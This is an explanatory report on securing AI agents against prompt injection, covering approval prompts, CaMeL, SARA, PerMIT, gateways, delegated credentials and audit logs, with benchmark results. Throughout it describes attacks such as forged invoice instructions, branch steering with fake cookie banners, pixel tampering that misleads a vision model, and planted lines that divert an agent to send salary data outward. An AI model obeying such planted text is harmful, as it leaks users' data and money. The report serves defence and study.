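Harmful actions may be much rarer than one in a thousand. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor on Anthropic's internal agents examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That monitor is not auto mode, and the share it blocked is not the share that was harmful. But if one action in 47,000 were harmful, even the very careful reviewers would answer about 52,000 prompts for each harmful action they caught. Even with its low false alarm rate, the classifier, at its 83 percent catch rate, would block more than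 220 harmless actions for each harmful one it stopped.

### Feeling responsible for what a computer does

Approvals are also supposed to keep the person responsible. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) examined part of that idea in two experiments at University College Dublin. The experiments studied whether people feel they cause what a computer does on their instruction.

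They distinguished the immediate feeling of agency from a considered judgement about who caused something. To measure the feeling, they used intentional binding, people's tendency to perceive the time between their own deliberate action and its result as shorter than it was. Participants estimated intervals of less than a second, and underestimates counted as a sign of that feeling.

In the first experiment, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in half of the rounds, and in the rest they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Didion and colleagues recruited 36 people online and analysed the answers of 35.

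Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the beep. Their estimates of the time between the beep and the voice showed no clear error in either direction, and they overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference. They seemed to feel that they had caused the beep but not the square's movement. It was unclear whether they felt they had caused the computer's own action.

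The second experiment removed the beep, so that the voice responded directly to the key press, and replaced the square with a game character that won or lost points. The analysis included 47 of the 50 people recruited. They underestimated the time between the key press and the voice, which suggests that they felt agency over the computer's immediate action. This effect did not appear for the time between the voice and the character's movement, and choosing the direction again made no difference.

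This time Didion and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character's movement. Participants mostly said they had caused it when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had chosen, even if they won points. So the same people who showed no feeling of agency over the outcome still judged that they had caused it when their command was specific and the outcome mattered to them. The experiment doesn't show that the outcome has to matter, because the researchers didn't ask this question in a task without points.

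Nobody in these experiments used an AI agent or answered an approval prompt. The computer followed a fixed script, and nothing was at stake beyond points in a game. Neither study had a condition in which participants moved the object themselves, so the results can't show how much agency people lose by handing the action to a computer.

By analogy, approving a command the agent wrote may be more like pressing the space bar than an arrow key, so that people who do it don't see themselves as the cause. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test with real agents. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and consider their responsibility, and suggest that some added friction could help, but they did not test whether it does. Approval prompts are a form of friction, and the paid testers' catch rate fell as they saw more prompts.

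### When to ask

The best argument for asking the user is that she knows what she meant, while a classifier has to infer it from what she typed. A developer who reads "delete remote branches" can remember that she meant the copies on her laptop. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Having one Claude model check another is also a risk, because both could miss the same problem.

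A prompt also leaves a better record for attribution than auto mode does. An investigator can establish that someone at the developer's computer accepted a particular command at a particular time, whereas in auto mode the record shows only that a model classified the command as covered by her earlier message. But an approval given after 60 other prompts is weak evidence that she wanted the action, and it may protect the vendor more than it informs anyone. According to TecnoAndroid, the harness has the most complete information about what an agent does, yet the makers of coding agents leave responsibility with the user in their interfaces and terms of use.

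The argument for fewer prompts is that each unnecessary one makes people pay less attention to the next and more likely to turn prompts off. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual permissions. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design and have little to do with safety.

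Even people who pay attention to larger decisions may not judge them independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86 percent of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been assigned to favour. Because that option was assigned at random, the analysts' own preferences can't explain so much agreement. A person who approves an agent's recommendation may therefore be authorising it with little judgement of her own.

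On this evidence, asking about every command is a poor use of a person's attention, and Claude Code should ask only about actions that are hard to undo. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a developer can already name actions that must always prompt her, in every mode. By default, Claude Code also never automatically approves commands it recognises as deleting critical folders.

Under this approach, the agent would ask her before paying the plumber, because the payment happens once a month and is difficult to reverse. The prompt should show the payee, the account number and the sum, and her approval should cover only those values. She may not remember the plumber's account number, but a fixed rule could compare it with last month's and flag any change.

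## CaMeL and the plan fixed before the agent reads outside data

Approval prompts and classifiers check an action after the agent has read outside data, such as an invoice, when a stranger's text may already have shaped what the agent proposes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that fixes the steps before the agent reads such data. One model writes a complete program from the user's request alone, and ordinary software then runs it.

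CaMeL builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which separates the model that can act from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison, a developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem until the CaMeL paper.

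### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL handles a request as follows:

1. The planner, or privileged model, receives the user's request and a list of tools. It writes a program in what TechSpot describes as a stripped-down version of Python. The planner never sees an email, a document or a web page.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs something from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It can only return values for the program to use, such as a name or a sum.
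4. The interpreter tags every value with its provenance, meaning where it came from, and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that somebody wrote in advance. The policy examines the tags on the values in the call. The interpreter can then make the call, block it or ask the user.

CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, the word Hardy used for a reference that carries its own permission. But a CaMeL tag only describes a value, and the policy determines what is allowed based on that description.

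### The plumber's account number

Suppose the user again types "pay this month's invoice from the plumber". A simplified program, invented for illustration, might have three lines:

```
email   = search_email("invoice plumber", month="current")
invoice = extract(email, ["account", "amount"])
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter would tag the values roughly like this:

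| Value | Source recorded in the tag |
|---|---|
| "invoice plumber", "current" | The user's request, by way of the planner |
| `email` | Mailbox, message from an outside sender |
| `invoice.account` | The same outside message |
| `invoice.amount` | The same outside message |

Suppose the policy for `pay` accepts an account number from the user or from the bank's list of saved payees, and requires confirmation for any other. At the third line, the interpreter finds that the account number came from an outside email, so it stops and asks her to confirm it. It would do the same for a genuine invoice, because the tag records only where the number came from and not whether it is right.

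The program could instead take the account number from the saved payees and only the amount from the email. A forged account number would have no effect, because the program never uses it. The forger could still inflate the amount, so a sensible policy would also cap it. For a plumber she has never paid, there is no saved number, so the interpreter has to prompt her.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward her last ten bank statements. Even if this instruction completely fools the quarantined model, the model has no way to send anything, and the program has no line that forwards statements.

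### What outside text can still change

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines control flow integrity as the guarantee that the planner alone decides which function calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Outside text can influence which of the planner's branches the program takes if the planner wrote a condition that depends on that text, but it cannot add a step.

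This helps with attribution because the program is a written record of how the model understood the request before anyone else could influence it. If the program contains a payment, the payment did not come from an email. The planner may still have misread the request, so an investigator would have to compare the program with the request.

The fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. The quarantined model can return a forger's account number, and only a policy can then stop the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies off and on. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running on MiMo-v2.5. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

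A careless instruction can let outside text control the agent's steps despite CaMeL's protection. One test task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way while the policies were off. In general, CaMeL doesn't handle requests well when the steps are in the outside text, such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks", because the planner isn't allowed to read that text and so can't write the steps.

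*The LLMbda Calculus* also looks at the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted that as a success for the attacker. In the other, a document directed a payment, which CaMeL's designers had excluded from the attacks they meant to stop. Four independent systems failed on much the same cases, and *The LLMbda Calculus* presents this as a limit of tracking where information flows. The same limit seems to apply to the plumber's forged invoice, because the user asked the agent to pay what a document says and the document is false.

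The policies also depend on who writes them. Foerster and colleagues point out that writing them takes expertise, nobody has an automatic way to derive them, and users differ in what they are willing to share. A policy that allowed every message from the plumber's address would also allow messages from a thief who had taken over his mailbox. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL's policies are local in time and have no natural way to state a rule about a whole run. For example, an operator might want every invoice the agent opens to be eventually paid or reported to the user, which is hard to express as a check on single calls.

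### Results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use simulated banking, travel, workplace chat and office tools while exposed to text planted to divert them. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on information the agent finds along the way. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which proposes a competing design, tested CaMeL on both, using two small models that were old by 2026.

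| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 40.9% | 15.8% | 0.11% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 71.7% | 33.3% | 0.28% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 25.3% | 16.1% | 0.12% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0% | 49.4% | 30.9% | 0.21% |

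The task columns are for runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but its task completion rate was 16 to 40 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. The drop was larger on AgentDyn with both models, as one would expect when the agent can't revise its plan. Under attack, CaMeL could complete more tasks than the undefended agent. With the Gemini model on AgentDojo, it completed 78 percent of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 57 percent for the undefended agent, presumably because the planted text so often diverted the undefended agent from the user's task.

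Other reruns gave similar results for security but different results for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), also a paper on a rival design, adapted CaMeL's released code and recorded no successes in 629 attacks, but only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks were completed. The AgentDyn paper reported that CaMeL completed none of its benchmark's tasks. Results may vary partly because an automated benchmark has no user to answer confirmation requests, so the score depends on how the testers handle those requests. Researchers presenting rival designs also have little incentive to write good policies for CaMeL. CaMeL does reduce usefulness, but no single estimate of the loss is very reliable.

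Work on the design continues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends it to several agents that work together.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

CaMeL relies on tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email to a named address. The meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen. Computer-use agents therefore normally take a new screenshot before each step, but CaMeL doesn't let its planner see the screen.

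Foerster and colleagues have the planner write one program with branches for the situations it might meet. At each branching point, the program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A language model then checks that description against a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter uses the result to choose a branch. If the branch calls for a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

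To find the monthly forecast for Manchester, for example, the program has to check whether a browser is open, then whether it already shows a weather site, and include steps for each case. This makes the programs long. An average plan for computer use had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the computer-use plans were fallbacks that a given run never reached.

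They tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Their main result is that it retains up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance. They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the defense, with a limit of 15 steps, and it solved 109 tasks. They then gave those 109 tasks to the defended agent, which solved 62 (57 percent) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28 percent) on the first.

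For many purposes the single-attempt score is the relevant one, because a user can't repeat a task such as paying a bill five times and keep the best result. The comparison is a little unfair to the defended agent, because the researchers chose tasks that the undefended agent had already solved, and it would probably have failed some of them on a second run. On the other hand, the 15-step limit had already weakened the undefended agent, which scored 38 percent here but has a published score of 58 percent with 50 steps.

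The paper also claims an improvement of up to 19 percent for small open models, but that figure compares three attempts by the defended agent with one by the undefended agent. With one attempt each, the small model UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically without the defence and 51 with it. The defended version also used a separate frontier model to write its plans.

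These figures still show that an agent can plan before it reads outside data, which was not obvious. The quality of the planner mattered most. Three very different vision models scored within about three percentage points of each other on the same 60 tasks, while the choice of planner made a large difference on a smaller set. Better planners may therefore recover some of the lost performance. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

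A fixed plan still leaves computer-use agents open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Almost every plan for a browser includes a step that finds the cookie banner and clicks it. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, the vision model returns its position, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website without departing from the plan. The researchers checked the vision model's answer against the page's underlying structure, which worked for simple advertisements but failed for those that contain their own web code. In another test, they altered the pixels of a banner so that the vision model picked the wrong drug on a medical website and gave a plausible reason for the choice. A second model checking the first did not catch the error.

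Diverting a bank transfer would be harder, because the attacker would have to manipulate several specific steps in a coordinated way. But this version of CaMeL also has no policies. Applying a policy to clicks would require translating each click into what it means, which the researchers left for later work. If the agent pays the plumber through the bank's website, the interpreter types whatever account number the vision model read, without checking where the number came from. The user could inspect the plan before it runs, but that would mean reading 213 lines of code for one invoice.

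### SARA: permission from the request

SARA, the design in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, lets the agent read freely and plan as it goes. It sits between the agent and its tools and separates what prompted an action from what permits it. For example, a user who asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice has permitted the agent to send a file it hasn't found yet. If the document it finds contains an instruction to send a copy to another address, that instruction may prompt an action but can't permit it.

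SARA keeps three records for each task:

- A contract, drawn from the user's request alone, lists the kinds of effect she permits, the operations, their scope, and any values she gave.
- A list of action origins covers outside text that proposes an action. A separate model call examines each tool result in isolation and records the tool, the argument and the value that the text proposed. It doesn't try to decide whether the text is malicious.
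- An execution history holds the calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, with their results.

Once any outside text has proposed an action, every later call with a real effect needs full review. The call passes only if its goal is within the contract, the objects it depends on came from earlier steps that served the task, and each argument has support from the request, the history or a harmless default. Repetition doesn't give a value authority. If outside text first proposed an address as a recipient, finding it again in the history doesn't count as support, and the address needs independent support from the user's request.

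In the tests with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attacks on SARA succeeded in at most 0.63 percent of cases. SARA completed 6 to 12 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent, a much smaller loss than CaMeL's in the same tests. Removing the tracking of action origins raised attack success with GPT-4o-mini to 3 to 3.4 percent. Removing the execution history didn't weaken security, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by 10 to 13 points, because the agent could no longer justify values it had properly looked up. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

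SARA assumes that the user's request, the tool descriptions and its own software are sound. It offers no formal guarantee because the language models that write the contract and judge the calls can be wrong. It does not cover attacks that work purely through false data.

That exclusion matters for the plumber because it makes SARA's response depend on the invoice's wording, which is a poor guide to whether the invoice is forged. If the forged account number appears only in a box on the invoice, nothing in the text proposes an action, and SARA may never review the payment. If the invoice reads "please pay the following account", SARA records the number as proposed by outside text. On a strict reading of its rules, it would then refuse the payment, and it would also refuse to pay a genuine invoice with the same wording.

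### PerMIT: values the user typed or confirmed

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, take a stricter view of where authority comes from. Their design protects agents that keep a memory between sessions, where planted text can lie dormant for weeks. It trusts only what the user typed and what she confirmed on seeing the exact value. (A version for communities also lets users rely on each other's confirmations.)

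The main agent never reads untrusted memory. A quarantined reader without tools searches it, and the main agent receives a handle, a label that stands for a piece of text without revealing it. If the agent tries to pass a handle to a tool, the software displays the text, its source and the user's instruction, and requests a decision. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the agent can revise its plan as it receives confirmed information.

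The resulting property is called action integrity. For every call to a sensitive tool *t* and every argument *v* in that call:

*v* ∈ Typed ∪ Confirmed(*t*)

This means that by the time of the call, the user had either typed that exact value or approved it for that exact tool. Jiang and colleagues proved this for any agent behaviour and any attack, and used the proof assistant Lean to check the single-user version.

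In their example, a user types in her dentist's telephone number, and a web search then returns a page with a planted instruction to forward her files. In a later session, she asks the agent to email the dentist's number to her sister. The sister's address is accepted without a prompt because the user typed it. The body of the email is a handle that stands for other text. If that text is the planted instruction, it appears on her screen and she can refuse it.

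This rule works well for the plumber's invoice. She never typed his account number, so the software prompts her the first time. The next month the same number passes without a prompt, but a forged number would trigger a new one.

The proof assumes that the software labels sources correctly, keeps stored text unchanged and displays values faithfully. Lean checked a model of the system, and a real product could differ from it. The largest assumption is that users intend the values they accept. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, which is reason to doubt that assumption.

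Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an attack in one session and triggers it in a later one. In the main tests, between 0 and 80 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model and the type of memory. No attack succeeded when a language model made the decision at the confirmation step. But even when that step accepted everything, at most 10 percent succeeded, so much of the protection seems to have come from other parts of the design. The test is therefore limited evidence about the confirmation decision.

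The models that made these decisions also rejected between 8 and 32 percent of legitimate requests. The software asked for confirmation about once per ordinary test task. No people took part, so the study can't show how carefully users would read a confirmation request after seeing many of them.

A confirmation also ties a value only to a tool, and doesn't cover the purpose, the date or the other values in the call. If she has approved the plumber's bill one week and the electrician's the next, the agent could send the amount of the plumber's bill to the electrician, and every argument would pass. Jiang and colleagues describe a concurrent design, TMA-NM, that requires a new approval for each action. She could then stop the mixed-up payment if she noticed it, but she would have to approve the plumber's payment every month.

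## A refused tool call traced from instruction to audit record

CaMeL, SARA and PerMIT all check a tool call before it runs, but they protect the user only if the agent can't bypass the check. The check's position on the path also determines how much information it has. Surapani and colleagues' survey of 89 sources shows this with a hypothetical example in which a calendar assistant tries to email an employee's salary to a stranger.

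### Five layers and two graphs

The survey sorts everyone and everything involved in a tool call into five layers:

- Layer 0 is the human whose request starts the work.
- Layer 1 is the operator, who chooses the model and tools and sets the policies.
- Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the main agent, which interprets the request and decides which tools to call.
- Layer 3 contains any sub-agents to which the orchestrator hands parts of the task.
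- Layer 4 contains the tools and services that carry out the actions, such as a calendar or a mail server.

Two graphs connect these layers. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. A mailbox appears in both because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains text that strangers wrote.

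A good check uses both graphs. The delegation graph shows whether the user's request covers sending an email, and the provenance graph shows whether the recipient's address came from her or from a message in her inbox.

### The salary email

The user asks her assistant to "summarize this week's meetings". One invitation contains a planted line requesting that her salary information go to an outside address. The call then proceeds as follows:

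1. The system issues a task envelope, a machine-readable statement of what the task permits. This one permits reading the calendar for that week and nothing else.
2. The agent requests the calendar, and the check allows it.
3. The calendar returns the invitations, and the system labels their text as untrusted.
4. The agent follows the planted line and requests her salary from the human resources system. The check refuses, because that system is outside the envelope and the request derives from untrusted text.
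5. The agent proposes an email to the outside address. The check refuses again, because she delegated no permission to send anything and untrusted text may not trigger an action that sends data out.
6. The check writes a record of the proposed call, the rule it matched, the untrusted sources that influenced the call, and the outcome.
7. The user receives a readable account of the refused email. She can confirm the refusal, approve the email once, or narrow the agent's permission further.

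The survey presents this as one denied call, but the check refuses two. Neither refusal depends on recognising the planted line as malicious, so cleverer wording would not help an attacker.

The example depends heavily on step 1, which assumes that someone or something has already turned her sentence into "read the calendar, this week". Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that published standards can carry detailed permissions but that none translates ordinary language into them. Summarising is also easy to protect because it never requires sending anything. If she had asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, the envelope would have had to permit outside email, and only the source of the address would have revealed the attack.

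### Moving the check

The same email can get a different result if the check is placed elsewhere. The table follows the survey's account of five positions. The first three are usually inside the harness.

| Position of the check | Information it has | What it can do about the salary email |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Block it, but without knowing that the address came from an invitation, unless another component supplies that label |
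| At the orchestrator | The task, the earlier steps and the source labels | Refuse it for the reasons in the trace |
| Around the mail tool | The recipient and the other arguments | Refuse all outside recipients, but not tell this email from one she requested |
| At a separate gateway in front of the mail service | A valid token and the recipient | Refuse every outside email or allow this one, unless the token also carries the delegation record |
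| In the mail service | Usually only the account and the requested operation | Apply the account's own limits, with no knowledge of the task |

Checks close to the model have the most context but are the easiest for other software to bypass, while a check in the receiving service is hard to avoid but has little context. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several positions, along with a sandbox to limit damage to the computer. The harness must still pass along the task and the source labels, because a gateway that receives only a token has no more information about the user's request than before.

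Complete mediation means checking every access to every protected object. The principle long predates AI agents, and it is easy to violate by accident. If the harness checks calls to its email tool but also lets the agent run shell commands, a script can send the same message unchecked. A sub-agent with its own connection to the mail server creates the same gap. One remedy is to give the mail credential only to the gateway, so that attempts to send mail by any other route fail.

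Even under complete mediation, a check can test the wrong thing. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a managed service for running agents, every call passes through Amazon's permission system. The survey rates this highly for enforcement, but the system checks the agent's role, not the person who asked for the work. The problem is worse for an agent that works by clicking, because a gateway can check every click and still receive only a pair of screen coordinates.

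### When the agent's own machine is compromised

An attacker who takes over the machine that runs the harness can switch off any check there, falsify the source labels, edit the local logs, and use every credential the machine holds. Refusals that depend on labels from the harness then offer no protection.

A gateway on a different machine can still enforce the task envelope if it holds its own copy. In the calendar example, it would refuse the salary request and the email, because the envelope permits neither. The attacker could read the week's meetings, since the task allows that. If the gateway checks only the token, the attacker can do everything the token permits, which may be far more than the envelope allows.

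*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a design for this situation. Its threat model allows an attacker to fully control one agent in the chain, including the orchestrator, but assumes that the gateway, policy software, approval service and log store remain uncompromised. A gateway running beside the agent on the user's laptop would probably not satisfy that assumption, because an attacker who took over the laptop could control both.

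### Whose credentials the agent carries

Much of what a gateway or service can learn about a call depends on the credential sent with it. In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the user's own password, session cookie or access token, and the service records her as the actor. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, draws on public comments to discuss weak practices of this kind. According to an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns that shared credentials obscure who performed an action, which can become a legal problem for financial transactions and medical records. It also warns against long-lived keys and against running local agents with all the user's account permissions.

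An agent can instead act on the user's behalf under its own identity. OAuth, the standard many apps use to request access to an account in another app, supports this through an extension called Token Exchange. The token identifies both the user and the agent, and can also list the agents that handled the task earlier. A mail server that receives the token can log "calendar assistant, for this employee", and an auditor can answer two of the three questions from that entry.

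Products don't always keep the two identities separate. TecnoAndroid reports that Microsoft gives agents their own identities in Entra but attributes risky activity to the user when an agent acts on her behalf, and that an access policy aimed at the agent doesn't cover those requests. Bedrock Agents' records have the opposite gap, because they identify the agent's role well but the role contains nothing about the human whose task the agent was performing.

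Even a token that names both parties can permit too much. An ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient, the task or the number of messages, and it may remain valid after the task ends. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, helps somewhat by letting an agent start with narrow permission and request more when an operation needs it. Tokens can also be stolen, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting them in September.

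### Narrowing permission at each handover

A sub-agent given part of a task usually needs less authority than the orchestrator that delegated it. Token Exchange can record the handover, but it doesn't by itself reduce the permission. In Muruaga's design, the infrastructure calculates a smaller permission at every step, and the agents can't influence it.

He describes a permission as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the set of resources an agent may use, *A* the types of action, *D* the classes of data, and *X* the combinations of actions that are forbidden. The sub-agent receives the overlap between the orchestrator's permission and whatever its own role allows:

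*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A sub-agent can't be given any resources, actions or data classes that the orchestrator lacks, and it inherits the orchestrator's prohibitions in addition to its own. If the orchestrator may use the calendar and the mailbox, and the sub-agent's role covers the calendar and the contact list, the sub-agent gets only the calendar, and so does an attacker who takes it over. Signed chains of permission can carry these restrictions between companies if the receiving company understands them.

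### A declared task can't grant access

*Bounded Agents* also has whoever starts a session declare what it is for. The declaration lists the resources and actions the task needs and anything it must avoid. The policy software refuses actions outside it, even if the agent would otherwise have permission. The rule for accepting a declaration Ψ is that

*R*(Ψ) ⊆ *R*(*S*) and *A*(Ψ) ⊆ *A*(*S*)

so every resource and action in the declaration must already be in the permission. It follows that any resource or action the declaration admits was permitted without it.

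The rule matters because a declaration only states a purpose. Suppose a clerk has no access to salary records and declares the task "prepare a report on everyone's pay". If the declaration could add permission, he would gain access by describing a task that needs it, and the agent would become a confused deputy. Under Muruaga's rule, the system rejects the declaration when the session starts. The rule also limits the harm from mistakes. A declaration that is too narrow blocks some legitimate work, and the user can correct it, but one that widened permission by mistake could expose the records before anyone noticed.

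### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A check that evaluates each tool call separately can approve every step of a data leak. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to email people outside the company, but reading a confidential file and then emailing it to a stranger is a leak. This is the aggregation problem, in which permitted steps add up to a forbidden result.

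Information can combine in the same way without any suspicious action. Suppose a database reveals the total pay of a group but not individual salaries. Someone can request a department's total, then the total without one colleague, and subtract to find that colleague's salary. An agent makes such inferences easier because combining sources is part of its job. With access to a calendar, location history, email and contacts, it could work out a relationship that isn't recorded in any of them. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of protection, from access tokens to sandboxes, and found none that limits the total use of information to what the task requires.

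Muruaga addresses the part of the problem that involves actions. The gateway records the types of action in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading confidential data and sending it outside. It can also forbid longer sequences that wouldn't match the pair, such as reading a document, copying it to another file and sending that file to a colleague.

He tested the design on public collections of simulated attacks. On one of them, InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When he removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9 percent of the attempts succeeded, so the protection depends on someone listing every dangerous combination. Even with the complete list, 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks that do harm in a single step succeeded.

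In another test, on AgentDojo, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had been completely taken over. Without the design, attacks that sent data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the application, and with it none did. The success rate of attacks that manipulated records fell from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. Most of those that still succeeded created calendar events during tasks that already allowed the agent to write data. In separate runs, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. Muruaga wrote the policies and designed the adaptive attacks himself, so outside testing could well find gaps. He also reports a gap that he left open deliberately. The history covers a single session,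 so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next.

Declarations normally only narrow what the agent may do, but a declaration that explicitly permits both actions in a forbidden pair lifts the ban on that pair for the session. A user who asks the agent to read a report and email it to a client needs this exception. But the ban covers types of action, not particular documents, so lifting it for one report also removes a protection for other files within the task's scope. Text planted later can't lift a ban, because the exceptions are fixed before the session begins, but it can exploit an exception that the user's task has already created.

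### What an audit record needs

The table combines fields that Surapani and colleagues and Muruaga recommend and sorts them by the question they help answer.

| Question | Fields to record | What can remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which software acted? | The agent and its operator, the model, the tool and its version, any sub-agent, the credential, the time | Whether a thief was using the credential |
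| Whose authority did it use? | The person or organisation that delegated the task, every handover, the permission and its expiry at the time of the call, the policy version and rule, any approval | Whether that person was entitled to delegate it |
| Did the instruction call for the action? | The user's own words, the task envelope, the full arguments, the source of each argument, the tool results the agent had read | What the user meant, if her words were ambiguous |

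The record should include refused calls. In the salary example, a log of only allowed actions would show an assistant reading a calendar and nothing unusual. The record also needs a separate entry for the result, because Muruaga's gateway writes its entry before the action runs and can't show whether it succeeded.

If the log store is unreachable, his gateway refuses the action. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Someone could still delete the newest entries undetected unless the operator keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

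Cryptography helps less with the third question. A signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated a task, but not that she understood and intended a particular effect. Surapani and colleagues call proof of that intent "intent non-repudiation" and regard it as an open problem that better signatures can't solve. Recording the user's exact words and the source of each argument gives an investigator better evidence, but it also adds private material to the log that a thief would want.

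The entries are usually spread across several companies, and investigators need a shared identifier to connect them. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and the identity company Strata, only 28 percent of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

### Who is responsible for the controls

Published guidance differs on who should answer for an agent. TecnoAndroid compares five documents and finds that only two assign ownership of the agent's identity, and those two divide it differently. By its account, Microsoft holds the customer responsible for an agent's actions whether the customer rents basic infrastructure, a development platform or finished software. Amazon Web Services places final responsibility for behaviour and permissions on whoever assembles the system. The Cloud Security Alliance wants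 a named "Agent Owner" who can't pass the responsibility on.

The other two documents are less definite. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, asks for one accountable party per component but describes shared responsibility at the highest levels of autonomy. Anthropic distinguishes the model, the harness, the tools and the environment but doesn't formally divide duties among them. TecnoAndroid paraphrases these documents rather than quoting them, so its comparison is weaker evidence than the documents themselves. A company in a dispute should rely on its contract.

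Even where the guidance is clear, the responsible party may lack the evidence. TecnoAndroid gives the example of a coding agent that reads a malicious support ticket and uploads a change to GitHub with the developer's token. The harness has the instruction, the tool server has a token, and GitHub has a record of a developer uploading code.

NIST's work so far describes what identity systems should do but leaves responsibility largely unassigned. Its February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), seeks public comment on how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined. Surapani and colleagues cite the draft as calling for logs that agents can't tamper with, but it only seeks comment on how to achieve that.

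In October, NIST went further with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles every agent should have its own identity traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and revocable access, and a record it can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as the check in the salary example does. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

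The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and offers no practice guide. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.) The February draft limited the project's first phase to agents inside organisations and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources. It therefore left out cases such as a bank receiving a payment from a customer's agent. Biometric Update reports that NIST now also plans demonstrations for consumers.

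## Signed purchase permissions for shopping agents

A bank that receives an agent's payment order doesn't learn what the user asked for. A mandate, which is a user's digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or do, gives the seller and the payment companies part of that information. They can check it without relying on the agent's account of what the user wanted.

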